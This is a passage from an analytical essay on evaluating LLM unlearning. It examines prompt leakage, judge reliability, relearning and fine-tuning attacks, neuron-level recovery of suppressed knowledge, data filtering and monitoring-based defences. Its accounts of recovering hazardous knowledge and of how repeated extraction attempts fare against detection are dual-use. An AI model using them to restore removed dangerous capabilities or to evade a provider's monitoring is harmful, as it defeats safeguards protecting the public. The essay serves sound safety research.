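| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5%, 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0%, 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0%, 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0%, 95.0% |

The leak rate was 87.5% for what the paper calls the unprotected base model, presumably the fine-tuned model before unlearning. The abstract pairs forget quality above 0.91 with leak rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, but the 84.3% is for RMU, whose forget quality was only 0.765. The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 had leak rates of 72.8% to 75.3%. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes the result as a gap between looking forgotten and being resistant to recovery.

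Some of the leaks are clearly real, because a model would be unlikely to guess them. The AltPO model generated the claim that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. The paper's main example, in which the SimNPO model names Kuwait City as Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, is less convincing because a model that had never seen the biography could guess this from his surname.

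The paper doesn't report a reference model's leak rate, which would show how much guessing contributes. That rate could be high because retrying failed prompts, like repeated sampling, gives a model extra chances to guess.

The paper also reports no leak rate for plain English questions under the same judge. The closest comparison is the "direct" style, which produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, more than the average across styles for three of the four methods. Clever prompting may therefore explain little of the result. Either the judge was too lenient, or the models would have revealed many of the facts when asked plainly. A high forget quality on only 40 questions doesn't rule out the second explanation.

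To check the judge, one of the researchers marked ten replies without seeing its scores and agreed with it on seven. In one of the disagreements, the SimNPO model described Al-Kuwaiti's parents as an architect and a journalist. The reference answer described them as a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. Gupta and colleagues cite the judge's strong correlation with ROUGE-L (r = 0.92) as support, but ROUGE-L also gives this false reply a high score, because it contains 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order.

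The judge also erred in the other direction, scoring a reply that stated the correct answer at 0.190, which counted as forgotten. Four of the ten audited scores lie within 0.015 of the 0.2 threshold, so a slightly different threshold would have changed their classification. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover different methods and prompt styles, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

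Leakage scores for the same question and style hardly correlate between methods (r between −0.02 and 0.29), which is another sign of noise. All four unlearned models came from the same fine-tuned model, so many of the same questions should have leaked in all of them, either because the answers were easy to guess or because the fine-tuned model had learned them strongly.

Gupta and colleagues also asked plain questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This test counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, a different criterion from the adversarial tests, so the rates are not comparable. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, whichever method they used. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Hindi would share almost no words with them and would not count as a leak. The paper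 gives no multilingual rate for the model before unlearning.

The study is good evidence that a model with high forget quality on a small set may still answer reworded questions correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how much knowledge remained. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) had already tested changed prompts on a broader range of models, using eight unlearning methods, three model families and WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge.

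### Recovery after retraining

Someone who can train a model further may recover knowledge that prompts do not elicit. In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test in which an attacker retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. They then tested the model on other facts of the same kind, which the attacker could not work out from the first set. If the model answers those correctly, the knowledge must already have been in its weights. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), retraining brought accuracy back to 88% of its level before unlearning.

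That percentage is easy to misread. Suppose a model's accuracy is 64% before unlearning, 30% after it and 58% after retraining. There are two ways to express the recovery:

- Share of the original accuracy = 58/64, or 91%.
- Share of the loss recovered = (58 − 30)/(64 − 30), or 82%.

Recovery measured as a share of the original accuracy is already 47% before any retraining, partly because some guesses are correct. Recovery measured as a share of the lost accuracy starts at zero, and correcting for guessing doesn't change it because the chance level cancels out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses the second kind of measure, the proportion of unlearned knowledge that an attack restores, and reports it separately from forgetting and utility.

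The amount of accuracy a model regains after retraining can be misleading when methods start from different levels. If one model rises from 30% to 50% and another from 45% to 50%, the second regains much less, but both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had nearly identical accuracy on the forget set before retraining. Adding the paper's own method, MCU, lowered accuracy after retraining on both datasets compared, so newer methods can make recovery harder.

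What a recovery test shows depends on the retraining material:

| Retraining material | Situation it represents | What it means if the answers return |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set itself | an attacker who already has the material | little without a reference model, because the training also teaches the answers |
| Related facts that do not give away the test answers | an attacker who has part of the material | the model probably still stored the answers |
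| Harmless text | a customer adapting the model for ordinary use | the forgetting is fragile, even with no attacker |

*BLADE* (2026) shows that strong forgetting does not guarantee resistance to retraining. On TOFU's 40-question set, a judging model gave the paper's method a leakage score of 0.010, compared with 1.230 to 1.825 for six older methods. But the method's forgetting still weakened after one more pass of training on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes the necessary comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. Its method, DareU, resisted relearning less well than that model, but better than gradient ascent, NPO or training towards "I don't know".

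*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data that did not overlap with the removal request can also bring answers back. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model could therefore unintentionally undo some of the forgetting. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model should repeat the forgetting test after a typical fine-tuning run.

Relearning tests need a control, because a model that can no longer learn anything will also fail to relearn the forgotten facts. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that models with similarly low relearning can differ substantially in their ability to learn new tasks. Training the unlearned model on a new, harmless task would show whether further training is ineffective only for the forgotten material or in general.

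*Erase or Hide?* (ICLR 2026) offers an explanation for recovery. It finds that widely used unlearning methods leave the knowledge in place and create "spurious unlearning neurons" that suppress the answer. Later training can weaken these neurons, so that the model gives the answer again.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, tested publicly available models that had unlearned cybersecurity material. They reached a similar conclusion, that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. 新智元 reports that they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the four answer letters. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before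 unlearning.

In some of these models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because restoring the neurons requires knowing their original state, and anyone with the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one.

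If a team spends a week trying to recover removed knowledge from a model and fails, a more skilled team or one with more computing power may still succeed. A developer who reports a failed attack should state what access the attackers had to the model, how much time and computing power they used, and how well the same attack worked on the original model. If the attack also fails on the original, it is too weak to test the unlearned model.

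### From a quiz to a dangerous task

Li and colleagues describe their WMDP benchmark as a proxy measurement for hazardous knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions are much cheaper and safer than a test in which people attempt something dangerous. But they don't test whether someone can work out which questions to ask, put the answers together and fix what goes wrong, as a real task requires.

How much a drop in quiz accuracy reduces a person's success at a task depends on what other sources the person can use. Suppose a task requires ten pieces of information and the model gives each one correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It gives all ten correctly 35% of the time. If unlearning lowers the probability for each piece to 80%, the chance of getting all ten from the model alone falls by more than two thirds, to 11%. But if the person can find the missing pieces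 in a library, the task only takes more time.

Quiz accuracy also gives every question equal weight. A model may forget nine answers out of ten but keep the one that is hardest to find elsewhere. A model that forgets only that answer has a low forget rate but is much less useful to an attacker. Experts can give such questions more weight, but a list of the most important ones would itself be sensitive.

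Harmless facts can also combine into a harmful answer. For example, a model that has forgotten a private person's address may still know where they work, which station they commute from and what their house looks like in a published photograph. Each of these facts could be a control question, but together they may reveal the address. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises this problem for dangerous knowledge and adds that removing the harmless parts could strongly affect beneficial uses. A model can therefore have a forget rate of 100% and perfect retention but still give the answer that unlearning was meant to prevent.

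Skills are another difficulty, since a quiz mostly tests facts. *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm* argues that unlearning could remove skills too, because they depend on information, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. This is plausible, but the information behind a dangerous skill often supports ordinary work as well. Losing the ability to write Python would make a model worse at many kinds of cyberattack, but also nearly useless to most programmers.

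To test the claim that a model cannot help with a task, researchers need an experiment with the task itself or with a safe version that needs the same skills. One group of people could attempt it with the original model, another with the unlearned model and a third with only the internet. If the group with the unlearned model does no better than the group with only the internet, the unlearned model gives little extra help under those conditions. The groups need to be large enough, because a small experiment could easily miss a useful amount of help.

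A lower success rate on a harmful task doesn't determine how much less likely harm has become. Removing knowledge from one model may change little if an attacker can switch to another model that has it. But even a small obstacle could matter if few people would attempt the task and most of them would give up early.

### Refusals as control questions

Control questions usually test facts and general skills, so good retention does not show that a model still behaves safely. Suppose a chat model refused 190 of 200 harmful requests before unlearning and refuses only 152 of those 190 afterwards. It has retained 80% of its refusals, a serious loss that could go unnoticed if its MMLU score stayed the same.

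*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out that unlearning may conflict with existing safety mechanisms. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it. After unlearning the subject, it may fail to recognise such a request and answer with whatever related knowledge remains. WMDP accuracy would be low and MMLU accuracy high, as intended, even though the model had become more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

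In a study of repeated knowledge edits, Li and colleagues report that a few dozen edits can also weaken a model's safety to some extent, even if the model has had safety training. They used TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which measures whether it can tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Neither test measures refusals, and a model that correctly identifies a toxic statement may still write one on request. Lower scores on both tests could also come from the general damage that many edits cause rather than from a specific loss of safe behaviour.

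An evaluation of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, measures the refusal rate alongside MMLU. A single refusal rate can hide damage, however, because the model may refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Two separate sets of controls avoid this:

- Harmful requests that the original model refused, on the unlearned subject and on others. The model should still refuse them.
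- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and that the original model answered. The model should still answer them.

Testing on harmless requests is especially important for methods that train the model to reply "I don't know", since the model can start giving this reply to questions outside the targets. On harmful requests, the evaluator has to distinguish refusals from nonsense, because a garbled reply gives no dangerous help but doesn't show that the model still recognises what it should refuse.

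### Leaving material out of training

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

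Removing documents about attacks doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still passed 81% of the test and scored 48 points above its predecessor. Without the removal, the gap would have been 57.5 points. The removal reduced the model's hacking ability but came far from eliminating it, probably because hacking depends heavily on programming and reasoning, which a model can learn from harmless code.

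Filtering may work better on specialised facts that appear in few other places. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, for instance, removed nearly half of the biology knowledge that WMDP measured. But neither filtering nor unlearning prevents a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies.

The advantage of filtering is that, if the filter caught every copy of the material, the model has no suppressed knowledge to recover, and an attacker has to teach it the facts from scratch. The DareU results are consistent with this, since the model retrained without the forget set resisted relearning better than any of the unlearned models.

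However, filtering must happen before training, so it can't handle a later removal request unless the developer retrains the model. The model can also lose useful knowledge if the filter removes legitimate material. Both methods should therefore be tested with the same control questions. Testing a filtered model also requires a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data, and training one is expensive if the model is large.

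### When suppression may be enough

Suppression can still be useful despite the recovery results. Companies that offer a model as an online service can keep its weights private, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues suggested that a provider could unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving a closed model, so that attackers who get past its other defences find less. An attacker who needs many attempts is also more likely to be caught.

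Suppose each attempt extracts the answer with probability p, and the provider independently detects and blocks it with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of getting the answer first is

(1 − d)p / (d + (1 − d)p).

With a detection rate of 20%, lowering p from 90% to 10% reduces the attacker's chance of eventual success from 78% to 29%. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds at either value of p. Suppression is therefore more effective when combined with monitoring.

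The benefit depends on how much harder unlearning makes each attempt. If Gupta and colleagues' leak rates were per attempt, unlearning with NPO would lower p from 87.5% to 72.8%, but the attacker's chance of success would fall only from 78% to 74%. A provider should therefore measure the leak rate per attempt against the whole service, including refusals and filters, rather than rely on the model's forget rate.

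Suppression is also weaker if the service lets customers fine-tune the model, because this may bring the knowledge back. The provider can screen the training data, but if harmless data can undo the forgetting, the provider would also have to test the resulting model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A safety claim about such a model needs evidence from retraining as well as from prompts, and the budget for the retraining tests should match a serious attacker's.

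Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, set different standards for different kinds of material. They consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text under ordinary conditions, because the risk is that the model reproduces the text for someone who asks. For memorised personal data, they also want the unlearning to weaken the model's internal representation. For hazardous knowledge, they require equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, a standard that none of the methods they reviewed meets.

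That last standard may be stricter than a well-monitored service needs. But it may be too weak for open weights, because a retrained model can still learn dangerous facts from other documents or infer them from harmless ones.

A person who requests legal erasure may object to the model storing their data even if no user ever sees it. The applicable law determines whether suppressing the data satisfies the request. The technical evidence should include membership and recovery tests, with results close to those of a reference model.
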